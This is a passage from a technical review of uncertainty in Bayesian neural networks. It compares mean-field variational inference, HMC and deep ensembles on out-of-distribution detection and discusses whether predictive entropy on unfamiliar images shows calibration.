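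The temperature that makes the mean-field variance match the exact variance is then the inverse of the ratio in the table. For familiar inputs, it is 0.53 with 2 weights and 0.05 with 1,024; for unfamiliar inputs, it is 10 and 1.02, respectively. No single temperature is right for both kinds of input, because changing $T$ rescales the variance in all directions by the same factor, while the errors differ by direction.

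Tuning the temperature on held-out images from the training source can therefore correct a network's underconfidence on familiar images while making it more overconfident on unfamiliar ones. In the two-class version of the two-weight example, the mean-field classifier was 90 percent confident on the unfamiliar input, compared with 74 percent for the exact posterior. Lowering the temperature to 0.53 corrects the variance on familiar inputs but raises the classifier's confidence on the unfamiliar one to 92 percent.

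Odgers and colleagues checked the pattern on regression datasets from the public UCI repository. They passed the inputs through 500 bell-shaped functions and ran linear regression on the results, so the exact posterior was still available. They sorted each dataset by one variable, set aside one part as unfamiliar test points, and split the rest at random into training and familiar test points. For 15 such splits, they searched a grid of 100 temperatures for the one that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones, using several measures of distance.

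The temperature that gave the best agreement with the exact posterior was below 1 for training points and familiar test points, on every dataset and by every measure. It was always higher for unfamiliar points, and often above 1. These temperatures don't necessarily give the best accuracy.

### How far the linear results reach

Odgers and colleagues prove their results only for linear regression and say that a complete investigation of neural networks is beyond the scope of their paper. But they do see similarities with neural networks. Foong and colleagues found too little variance on some unfamiliar inputs, and Coker and colleagues found reversion to the prior on familiar ones. Neural networks also resemble the extreme case in that the training data sharply constrain a few directions in weight space and leave most directions nearly free.

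In their one experiment with neural networks, they trained two mean-field networks, 16 and 512 units wide, on noisy points from a sine curve. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the wider network had much broader error bars. They call this preliminary evidence. The experiment had no exact posterior for comparison, so it shows that the variance increased with width but doesn't show how much of the variance was excessive.

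If the pattern extends to image classifiers, both errors would reduce the difference in predictive entropy between familiar and unfamiliar images, which would lower AUROC. Excess logit variance would tend to raise the entropy of confidently classified digits, and missing variance would lower the entropy of letters. It would also be misleading to call a mean-field network overconfident or underconfident without saying on which images.

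The mean-field approximation can't fully explain the cold posterior effect, because Wenzel and colleagues found the effect without it. They sampled with a stochastic-gradient relative of HMC, which doesn't assume independent weights. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect separately through the selection of clean training examples, through altered copies of the training images, and through the prior. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that researchers have struggled to identify the conditions under which it appears. Odgers and colleagues accept these causes and add one that operates even if the prior and the likelihood are correct.

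Wenzel and colleagues also ran a control on synthetic data generated by networks with weights drawn from the prior, so the model was correct by construction. The best temperature was 1 with both HMC and their faster sampler. The correct prior and likelihood for real images are unknown, so a wrong choice of either could explain the poor predictions at $T = 1$.

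## The view that the prior and the model are at fault

Critics and defenders of mean-field networks both treat the exact posterior as the standard for approximations. Other researchers doubt that the exact posterior would be uncertain on unfamiliar images. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, complain that papers on new approximations, such as Louizos and Welling's, routinely use OOD benchmarks and so give the false impression that the exact posterior is good at detecting OOD inputs. If the exact posterior is not good at this, a closer approximation to it may do no better on letters than a mean-field network.

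### How exact inference can be confident everywhere

Henning and colleagues imagine a model that contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and $g$ generates the data. Once the training data have ruled out $h$, the posterior has no uncertainty about the function anywhere, including at inputs far from the data. The inference is exact and the model contains the true function, so neither approximate inference nor misspecification causes this certainty.

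The functions that fit the training data may agree or disagree on unfamiliar images, depending on the prior over functions. In a neural network, the architecture and the prior over the weights determine that prior indirectly. If the weight prior is an independent Gaussian for each weight, it is hard to tell from it what the functions look like.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, study this prior through the Gaussian processes to which very wide networks converge, because exact inference is possible there and no approximation can distort the result. A Gaussian process is defined by its mean, here zero, and its kernel $k(x, x')$, the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. With noise variance $\nu$, the variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ after training is

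$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \nu I)^{-1} k_*$$

The vector $k_*$ holds the covariances between $x_*$ and the training inputs, and the matrix $K$ holds those among the training inputs. The first term is the prior variance at $x_*$, and the second is how much the data reduce it.

One popular kernel is the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, $\exp(-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2\ell^2)$. Its prior variance is 1 everywhere and its covariance fades with distance, so the data reduce the variance only near the training inputs. D'Angelo and Henning loosely describe the posterior variance as a constant minus the density of the training inputs, which is what OOD detection requires.

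The kernel of a wide ReLU network has neither property. Its prior variance changes with the input, and they found no sign that its covariance works like a measure of distance. The simplest case has one hidden layer and no biases. With suitable scaling, its kernel is

$$k(x, x') = \frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{\pi}\big(\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two inputs. The table gives the variance after training on a single point at $(1, 0)$, with $\nu = 0.01$ and $\ell = 1$:

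| New input | Variance, RBF kernel | Variance, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the training input | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.56 | 0.0001 |
| (3, 0) | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| (0, 1) | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for any positive $\alpha$, so an observation at one input determines the function, up to noise, along the ray from the origin through that input. The variance at a tenth of the training input, which for an image would be a much darker copy, is a hundred times lower than at the training input itself. Biases break the exact proportionality, but the example shows how exact inference can produce uncertainty that is largely unrelated to distance from the data.

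D'Angelo and Henning compared the kernels on points drawn from two clusters in the plane. Uncertainty followed the data closely with the RBF kernel, but visibly less well with the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network. Finite networks sampled with HMC behaved similarly to their infinitely wide counterparts, even at moderate widths. A network with cosine activations behaved much like the RBF kernel, so changing the architecture can fix the problem, at least in two dimensions.

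### Choosing a better prior

The weight prior also affects out-of-distribution uncertainty. D'Angelo and Henning used HMC on a one-dimensional regression to compare two Gaussian priors for the same network, one whose variance shrinks with the width of the layer and one whose variance doesn't. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from it was very different. A researcher therefore can't tell from performance on familiar inputs which prior will behave well on unfamiliar ones.

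One could choose the prior over functions first and then look for a weight prior that produces it. The Ridgelet prior, for example, makes a network's random functions resemble those of a chosen Gaussian process. But like the other methods of this kind that D'Angelo and Henning review, it does so only on a region of inputs that the researcher specifies in advance. Since the OOD images could be almost anything, D'Angelo and Henning liken choosing the region to training on OOD data.

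They also suspect that good generalization conflicts with high uncertainty on OOD inputs. In their example, the data follow a periodic curve. A periodic kernel had a lower test error than the RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029), but it stayed confident far from the data because it implies that the pattern continues. This confidence is justified if the pattern does continue. A useful assumption about unobserved inputs necessarily reduces uncertainty about them.

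The evidence from images is weaker. D'Angelo and Henning split MNIST into pairs of digits, treated each pair as a regression problem with labels $-1$ and $1$, and trained an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer on 1,000 images per pair. In the case they illustrate, the least uncertain Fashion-MNIST image had a much lower variance than the most uncertain test digit. That comparison uses two extremes, and any imperfect detector would produce such a pair. Their stronger evidence is that, on planes through three images, the points of lowest uncertainty were not necessarily digits.

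They measure uncertainty by the spread of function values, which they prefer to predictive entropy because entropy is also high for ambiguous images. They acknowledge that the link between the RBF kernel and the density of the data probably gets much weaker as the number of input dimensions grows. The case against common priors is therefore strongest in low dimensions, as is the case against independent weights.

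### Confidence along a ray

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident along almost any ray from the origin, which suggests that the architecture is partly at fault. Dividing all the logits by a constant only delays the increase in confidence. The theorem is less relevant to images, however, because their pixel values are bounded.

In a Bayesian average of ReLU networks, the theorem applies to each sampled network but not to the average. Far enough from the training data, each network puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the averaged probability of each class approaches the share of networks that favour it. If three quarters favour one class and a quarter another, the averaged confidence tends to 0.75 and the predictive entropy to 0.56 nats, all of it mutual information. Averaging can therefore keep the confidence below 1, even with a Gaussian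 approximation to the posterior, but only if the sampled networks disagree about the class.

Hein and colleagues also prove that a single network of another type becomes uncertain far from the data with no averaging at all. In an RBF network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps $e^{-\gamma\|x - x_l\|^2}$ centred on the training inputs $x_l$. The bumps vanish at a distance, so all the logits tend to zero and the probabilities become equal. Let $A$ be the largest difference between two classes' weights, summed in absolute value over the bumps. Every one of the $K$ probabilities is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest training input satisfies

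$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, all the probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 beyond a distance of 2.64.

In D'Angelo and Henning's experiments, the spread of function values under a Bayesian RBF network shrank towards the edge of the plane, so a detector based on disagreement would be less likely to flag inputs there. If the network is a classifier without output biases, a detector based on predictive entropy would be more likely to flag them, because every sampled network gives nearly equal logits for all classes and the entropy is therefore close to its maximum.

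### HMC on an image classifier

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a ResNet-20 trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. They replaced the ReLU with Swish, a smooth activation, and gave each weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5. They left out data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), which has no clear interpretation as a likelihood. Three chains produced 240 samples each after a warm-up of 50. Each sample took about 70,000 gradient computations on the whole training set, and the full run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips.

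Nobody can prove that a chain has converged, so Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation within chains with the variation between them. They found good agreement for about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on test images, but for some of the weights the chains clearly sampled different regions. The samples are therefore a better reference for the exact posterior's predictions than for its distribution over weights.

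For OOD detection, they scored images by the confidence in the top class, a close relative of predictive entropy. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors:

| OOD images | AUROC, HMC | AUROC, deep ensemble | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC did better than the ensemble on both datasets, and Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Bayesian networks are good at OOD detection. But a random house number got a more confident prediction than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 12 percent of the time. House numbers are evidently easy to recognise as unfamiliar, since the Mahalanobis method hardly ever ranked them wrongly. If the samples represent the exact posterior well, HMC's remaining errors come from the prior, the architecture or the score, not from assuming independent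 weights.

HMC did worse on corrupted images. CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 test photographs altered by noise, blur and other corruptions at five intensities. The next table gives the accuracy of each method and two measures of how closely it matches HMC. Agreement is the share of images for which the method and HMC predict the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

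| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 0.334 |

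The mean-field network approximated HMC less closely than the deep ensemble did, although the ensemble is not designed to approximate the posterior. However, the mean-field network was more accurate than HMC on the corrupted images.

Izmailov and colleagues also plotted predictive entropy on the unaltered test images, where the mean-field network was more confident than HMC. This result from an image classifier supports the claim that mean-field inference removes uncertainty. It is also the reverse of what Odgers and colleagues' linear analysis would suggest for familiar images. One possible reason is that the mean-field network started from the weights of an ordinarily trained network and may have stayed near that one solution, while HMC moved among many.

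However, HMC's predictions were underconfident. The mean-field network and the deep ensemble departed from the posterior, which in this case made them better calibrated.

Izmailov and colleagues saw no need for cold posteriors and attributed the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation. Performance on familiar data also varied little over a wide range of prior variances, so they infer that the architecture shapes the prior over functions more than the weight prior does. This doesn't contradict D'Angelo and Henning, whose two weight priors also fitted the data about equally well and differed only on inputs away from it.

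### Weights that the training images never constrain

In a second paper, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain why HMC fares so badly on corrupted images. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, HMC was 44 percent accurate, while an ordinary network that approximates the single most probable setting of the weights reached 69 percent. The explanation is easiest to see in a fully connected network trained on MNIST:

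1. Some pixels near the border are black in every training digit, so the first-layer weights attached to them don't affect the fit and keep their prior distribution.
2. At test time, noise or added brightness gives the border pixels other values. Each sampled network multiplies these values by its own random weights and passes the result on to the next layer.
3. The random contributions add up. If 100 such pixels change from 0 to 1 and the prior variance is 0.01, the input to each hidden unit shifts by a random amount with standard deviation 1.

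Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights avoids this problem because it sets any weight that the data don't constrain to its most probable value, which is zero. The border pixels then have no effect on the network's output, whatever their values.

Izmailov and colleagues extend the result to any linear dependence, meaning a weighted sum of pixels that is the same in all the training images. The corresponding combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution. In a convolutional network, the dependence must hold within the small patches that the first layer processes. They tested this by adding noise to test digits along the 50 directions in which the training digits vary least. HMC's accuracy fell, while the ordinary network was very robust.

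Mean-field networks should be less affected by this problem. In the two-weight example, their variance across the data was only a tenth of the exact posterior's. This narrowness makes a mean-field network overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, but it also protects the network from random weights when the data are corrupted. The exception is pixels that are always black in the training data, because a mean-field network, like the exact posterior, keeps the prior for their weights.

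Izmailov and colleagues tested all three methods on MNIST digits with a fully connected network:

| Method | Unaltered | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Mean-field | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

These accuracies are for shifted images, which still belong to one of the classes the classifier was trained on. A digit classifier should confidently label a brightened 7 as a 7, but its predictive entropy should be high for a letter. SVHN's house numbers are shifted digits for a classifier trained on MNIST but belong to unknown classes for one trained on CIFAR-10. With MNIST as the training set and SVHN as the test set, HMC with a convolutional network was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network.

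Random weights that worsen the prediction for a brightened image of a 7 may be useful when the image shows a letter, because they make the sampled networks disagree. HMC's poor accuracy on corrupted images therefore doesn't imply that it would be confident about unknown classes.

Izmailov and colleagues propose repairing the accuracy with a prior for the first-layer weights that has covariance $a\Sigma_x + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the training images, $a$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Weights then have almost no prior variance in directions where the training images don't vary. HMC with this prior was competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions, though it still did worse than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. The prior presumably also reduces disagreement about unknown classes, which would be an instance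 of the conflict that D'Angelo and Henning describe. Izmailov and colleagues don't think detecting OOD images has to conflict with classifying shifted ones accurately, since deep ensembles do better than ordinary networks at both.

Small training sets leave more directions unconstrained. With 50 MNIST digits, HMC was 53.4 percent accurate and the ordinary network 66.4 percent, but with 1,000 digits both were about 90 percent accurate. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) reports that, with at most 5,000 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, Bayesian OOD scores outperformed the corresponding scores from networks with a single setting of the weights. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns accuracy on familiar classes and the second concerns detection of unfamiliar images.

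### Separating the two faults

An approximation that departs from its own posterior is at fault even if the prior is also bad. In the two-cluster regression of Foong and colleagues, HMC's predictions were uncertain in the gap between the clusters, but those of the mean-field network with the same prior were not, so the approximation caused the overconfidence there. Accurate inference also matters for improving the prior. If the fitted Gaussians stay narrow in directions that the data don't constrain, even a carefully chosen prior over functions may not affect the predictions.

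Henning and colleagues cite a different kind of evidence that the approximation is not the only fault. They note that Bayesian networks are often only marginally better at OOD detection than models without weight uncertainty. But large Bayesian networks almost always rely on approximate inference, so a small advantage could be due to the approximation or to the prior and model.

To separate them, one has to run HMC and mean-field inference with the same architecture, prior and training images, at a posterior temperature of 1, and compare their predictive entropy on the same OOD images. For a digit classifier tested on letters, the possible results are:

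| HMC's entropy on letters | Mean-field entropy on letters | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The approximation |
| Low | Low | The prior or the architecture |
| Low | High | The prior or the architecture, with the approximation masking it |
| High | High | Neither, for these images |

The diagnosis depends on how well HMC has converged. If predictive entropy under HMC is low, rerunning HMC with a different weight prior or activation function can show which part of the model causes this.

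The HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues comes closest to this design. Its mean-field network had the same architecture and prior variance as the HMC run and was more confident on the CIFAR-10 test photographs. But the study's comparison of OOD detection on SVHN and CIFAR-100 does not include the mean-field network.

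## Whether high entropy on unfamiliar images shows calibration

Comparing HMC with a mean-field network on letters can show which is more certain, but not whether certainty about a letter is a mistake. Having low entropy on familiar images and high entropy on unfamiliar ones is neither necessary nor sufficient for a classifier to be well calibrated.

### Entropy ignores the labels

Calibration has no meaning on images of letters, because none of the ten digits is a correct label. A program that assigns every digit a probability of 0.1, whatever the image, gets a perfect score on the OOD half of the test. It is also nearly calibrated on MNIST, because the ten digits are about equally common there.

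Statisticians judge probabilities with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a prediction $p$ once the label $y$ is known. It is proper if reporting the true probabilities $q$ gives the lowest expected penalty. The log loss, $-\log p_y$, is proper because its expected value is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p]$$

and the divergence is zero only when $p = q$. If a smudged digit is a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 7 with probability 0.3, reporting those probabilities gives an expected log loss of 0.61 nats, while reporting equal odds for the two gives 0.69. Predictive entropy contains no $y$, so a researcher who rewards high entropy favors the uniform prediction whatever the truth is.

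On familiar images, comparing entropy with log loss provides a check on calibration. A classifier is calibrated in the strict sense if, among all images with the same prediction $p$, the labels occur with frequencies $p$. Its expected log loss then equals its mean entropy. A network with a mean entropy of 0.04 nats and a mean log loss of 0.10 on test digits is therefore overconfident on average. Equality wouldn't prove calibration, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. The check can't be used on letters, because they have no log loss.

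Lakshminarayanan and colleagues handled the missing label in their accuracy curves by counting every prediction on a letter as wrong. Accuracy on letters is then zero, so the gap between confidence and accuracy equals the mean maximum confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, the gap on house numbers would be 0.800. The uniform prediction has a gap of 0.1, the smallest possible with ten outputs. Under this convention no ten-class classifier is calibrated on letters, but one that puts nearly all its probability on a single class is much further from calibration than one that spreads it over several.

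### Level and ranking

The level of the entropies and their ranking can point to different models. Take two ten-class classifiers:

| | Entropy, familiar images | Entropy, unfamiliar images | Mean entropy, unfamiliar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 on all | 0.6 on all | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 0.5 or 1.9, equally often | 1.0 or 1.8, equally often | 1.4 | 0.5 |

B's entropy distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones no better than chance, although B looks better when judged by mean entropy on unfamiliar images. An unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a familiar one only when the familiar image is at 0.5 nats, which is half the time. Rejecting images with entropy above 0.7 nats would exclude every unfamiliar image along with half the familiar ones, and raising the threshold to 1.85 nats would exclude only familiar ones.

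With A, any entropy threshold between 0.1 and 0.6 nats perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar images, and the user can set it just above 0.1 without seeing any unfamiliar images. But A is fairly confident about unfamiliar images. An entropy of 0.6 nats means a top-class probability between 0.71 and 0.89, so a user who accepts every prediction with a confidence above 0.7 would accept all of A's predictions on unfamiliar images.

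We can't tell from these numbers whether A or B is calibrated. On familiar images, A gives its top class a probability of about 0.98. That confidence is justified if A is right 98 percent of the time, but if A is right only 90 percent of the time, it is overconfident with the same entropies. B could be perfectly calibrated if half its familiar images are so blurred that their labels vary as widely as its probabilities.

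### Ambiguous images and novel ones

When some familiar images are ambiguous, high entropy does not reliably identify unfamiliar ones. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) shows this with artificial data. Entropy was low near the training data and high elsewhere when the classes were distinct. When the classes overlapped, entropy was also high in the overlap, so it could no longer distinguish a novel point from one between two classes.

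Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, built an image dataset called Dirty-MNIST, which adds digits with several plausible labels to the ordinary MNIST digits. A single network's entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones. But its entropy on clothing from Fashion-MNIST was arbitrary and overlapped with the values for digits, and the same item could get low entropy from one trained network and high entropy from another.

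Standard benchmarks hide the problem because their creators selected clear images. As Mukhoti and colleagues observe, if one already knows that ambiguity is low, high predictive entropy can come only from disagreement between the sampled networks. This may explain why predictive entropy detects OOD images about as well as mutual information does in their results for deep ensembles:

| Training images | OOD images | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
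|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.512 | 0.555 |

The ensembles had five networks for CIFAR-10 and three ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. ImageNet-O is a deliberately hard set of photographs from outside ImageNet's classes, and neither score is much better than guessing on it.

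Mutual information has an advantage over predictive entropy when ambiguous images are common. Mukhoti and colleagues ran active learning with ensembles of three networks. On ordinary MNIST, the ensemble needed 185 labelled digits to reach 90 percent accuracy when it chose them by predictive entropy, and 155 when it chose them by mutual information. Mutual information also did better on a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one, presumably because entropy kept selecting digits whose labels did little to improve the model.

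They also prove that a single network's entropy can't reliably separate ambiguity from novelty. Suppose an ambiguous digit and a shirt have the same predictive entropy under an ensemble, but the shirt has higher mutual information. The average entropy of the individual networks must then be lower for the shirt, so at least one network has lower entropy on the shirt than on the digit.

### Objections to mutual information

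Mutual information resolves the confusion only if it measures ignorance, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* argues that it measures conflict instead. Suppose there are two classes, and the sampled networks' probabilities for the first class are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a distribution statisticians often use to represent complete ignorance. The mutual information is then only 0.19 nats, out of a possible 0.69. It reaches its maximum when half the networks are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. But a model in that state has ruled out every intermediate probability, so it isn't completely ignorant.

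The same paper also objects to treating total uncertainty as the sum of ignorance and label noise. Before the model has seen any training data, total uncertainty and ignorance should both be at their maximum. If the two maxima are equal, as they are for entropy and mutual information, the label-noise term must be zero, however noisy the labels are.

The paper's experiments suggest that these objections matter in practice. The average entropy should approach the true level of label noise from below as the training set grows, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. When the images became so coarse that accuracy collapsed, mutual information stayed low in all but one case. To test the response to novelty, networks trained on rectangles were tested on irregular polygons. With a Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian around the most probable weights, almost all of the increase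 in entropy was in mutual information, while with a deep ensemble both mutual information and average entropy rose. Total predictive entropy behaved fairly sensibly, so the paper gives some support to using it, although mutual information was supposed to be the better measure.

Mukhoti and colleagues point out that label noise is defined only for in-distribution inputs, because an image that never occurs in the training source has no distribution of labels. On a letter, the average entropy still describes how undecided the individual networks are, but it doesn't estimate label noise.

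Mutual information may also be too small to use. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies networks that label every pixel of an image. In nearly all of them, mutual information was far smaller than average entropy. The imbalance was smaller for ensembles, which were also best at OOD detection.

Benchmark results count against these objections. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares three measures of disagreement for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and finds that mutual information separates familiar from unfamiliar images best. It adds that the result can depend on how the researcher constructs the OOD examples. But *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests fourteen methods on datasets where many people labelled each image, and finds that methods that detected OOD images well were not necessarily good at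 estimating how much a prediction could still improve, which is another common meaning of epistemic uncertainty.

### Whether uniform is the right answer

A uniform prediction scores best on this test for every letter, even an I that looks like a 1. If the I and the 1 are the same vertical stroke, no classifier can give a confident prediction for the 1 and a uniform prediction for the I.

A complete answer would include an eleventh outcome, "not a digit". Let $\pi$ be its probability for a given image, and let $p$ be the distribution over the digits if the image does show one. The complete answer has entropy

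$$H_{\text{complete}} = -\pi\log\pi - (1-\pi)\log(1-\pi) + (1-\pi)\,H(p)$$

A softmax over ten digits outputs only $p$. Suppose digits and letters arrive equally often, with ten equally common kinds of each. Half of all vertical strokes are then letters, so $\pi$ is 0.5 for a stroke, and the complete answer has an entropy of 0.69 nats. But $H(p)$ is zero, which is correct for the task the classifier was trained on, because a stroke that is a digit is certainly a 1.

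For a letter that resembles no digit, $\pi$ is close to 1, so $p$ hardly affects the complete answer and doesn't have to be uniform under probability theory. A uniform $p$ is still the cautious choice, because it limits the log loss to 2.30 nats whichever digit somebody later declares correct, and any other prediction risks more.

Letters that look like digits also limit the test results. If one letter in ten is an I, and the I's get the same near-zero entropies as the digits, the mean entropy on letters can't exceed about 2.07 nats. If the I's and the digits also rank at random among themselves, the AUROC can't exceed about 0.95.

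### How the choice of images decides the result

In other pairs of datasets, the supposedly unfamiliar images may belong to classes the model was trained on. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in 2023 that some popular OOD test sets for ImageNet consisted mostly of such images. It also describes a related mistake in a document benchmark, where a detector had an AUROC of 0.326 because memos, one of its training classes, served as the OOD class. Removing memos from the training data raised its AUROC on them to 0.911. An audit of 24 standard pairs of image datasets flagged only one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and the paper attributes this flag to the similarity of the two datasets rather than to the same mistake.

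A benchmark can also be clean but irrelevant to the intended use. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, predicted deaths in intensive care from tables of patient data. They rejected the usual practice of testing on new classes, because a hospital is unlikely to see an outcome other than survival or death. Instead they held out groups of patients, such as people with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment. None of their uncertainty scores reliably distinguished any group except newborns.

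The training method affects OOD detection even when the datasets are fixed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 versions of a ResNet-50 using 21 detection methods and four categories of OOD images. Average detection performance rose with accuracy on familiar images up to a point, then fell.

### The critique by Li and colleagues

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better datasets or scores won't solve the problem, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which trained label to assign, while OOD detection means determining whether the image comes from a different source. In the notation above, the classifier outputs $p$, but OOD detection requires $\pi$.

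Li and colleagues show that classifiers can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is right to be uncertain about their label even though they are in-distribution. When they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes, uncertainty scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.6. The scores were close to chance at detecting images of striped textures, because the classifiers were as confident about these as about familiar photographs. Across 14 models and several OOD datasets, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

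Training doesn't require a classifier to learn features beyond those it needs to tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. In the last hidden layer, the features of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats. Since the logits depend only on that layer, predictive entropy can't separate the two animals either.

They apply the same objection to Bayesian networks. They argue that with unlimited training data, the posterior collapses to a single setting of the weights and mutual information disappears, yet OOD images still exist. In an experiment with three ImageNet classes and a Laplace approximation for the last layer, OOD detection got worse as the training set grew. Henning and colleagues made a similar point with their example of two functions.

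However, the collapse is not inevitable, because more data narrow the posterior only in directions in which the inputs vary. In the two-weight regression example, no matter how many points lie along $(1,1)$, the variance across that direction stays at 1.9. The argument is therefore strongest when the unfamiliar images differ from the training images only in directions in which the training images vary.

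Li and colleagues also doubt two common remedies. Training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a set of outlier images improved detection on most benchmarks they tried, but cut accuracy on altered images of the trained classes by more than 10 percent. Adding an "unseen" class worked only for images similar to the outliers in its training data. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen class, detected bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice.

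Two papers from 2026 discuss the critique without disputing it. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) cites it as a reason not to judge epistemic uncertainty by OOD detection, though it still reports detection results. Balachandran calls his work complementary, because a badly constructed benchmark can be fixed, unlike the limitation that Li and colleagues describe.

The critique shows that neither high nor low entropy proves whether an image is familiar. Entropy can still be useful evidence, as the AUROC of 0.977 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN demonstrates. How much the confusion matters depends on the purpose. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a threshold set to reject OOD images also rejects many familiar images that the classifier got wrong with low confidence. Someone searching for new species would count those rejections as false alarms, but someone who wants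 to avoid acting on wrong labels would welcome them.

### The case for keeping the test

The test doesn't measure calibration, but its defenders can still object to a peak at zero entropy. If a network gives a photograph of a shoe a 0.999 probability of being a 7, anyone who acts on confident predictions will act on a false one. This is a failure whether we call it miscalibration, overconfidence or an answer to the wrong question. Part of a peak is excusable if it comes from lookalikes, such as the letter I and the digit 1, but confident labels for shoes are not.

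A classifier that always predicts a uniform distribution would have high entropy on unfamiliar images, but the in-distribution plot would reveal the problem, because its entropy on familiar digits would also be 2.30 nats. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports a milder case, in which AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10 with Bayes by Backprop or MC dropout were underconfident on familiar images too. This may explain their high entropy on unfamiliar ones.

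Ulmer and colleagues show why uncertainty on unfamiliar data should be judged alongside in-distribution results. They multiplied single entries in the patient data by up to 10,000, and most networks became more certain as the values became more extreme. Bayes by Backprop was one of the few exceptions, but it was also by far the worst at predicting deaths, with an AUROC of 0.63 on one of the two datasets, where the other neural networks reached about 0.84 or 0.85.

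### What the test supports

The test is better at revealing overconfidence than at showing that a classifier is well calibrated. A peak near zero in the entropy distribution for images that clearly show no trained class is good evidence of overconfidence on those images. The absence of such a peak shows only that the classifier is uncertain on that dataset. The test also does not cover deliberate tampering, since Arce and colleagues showed in 2025 that altered inputs can manipulate predictive entropy.

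Stronger claims need other measurements:

| Claim about the classifier | Measurement to report with the histograms |
|---|---|
| Its probabilities match the label frequencies | Log loss and expected calibration error on familiar images |
| It seldom makes confident predictions on unfamiliar images | Share of unfamiliar images above a stated confidence, with examples |
| It can separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones | AUROC on several OOD datasets, some of them close to the training classes |
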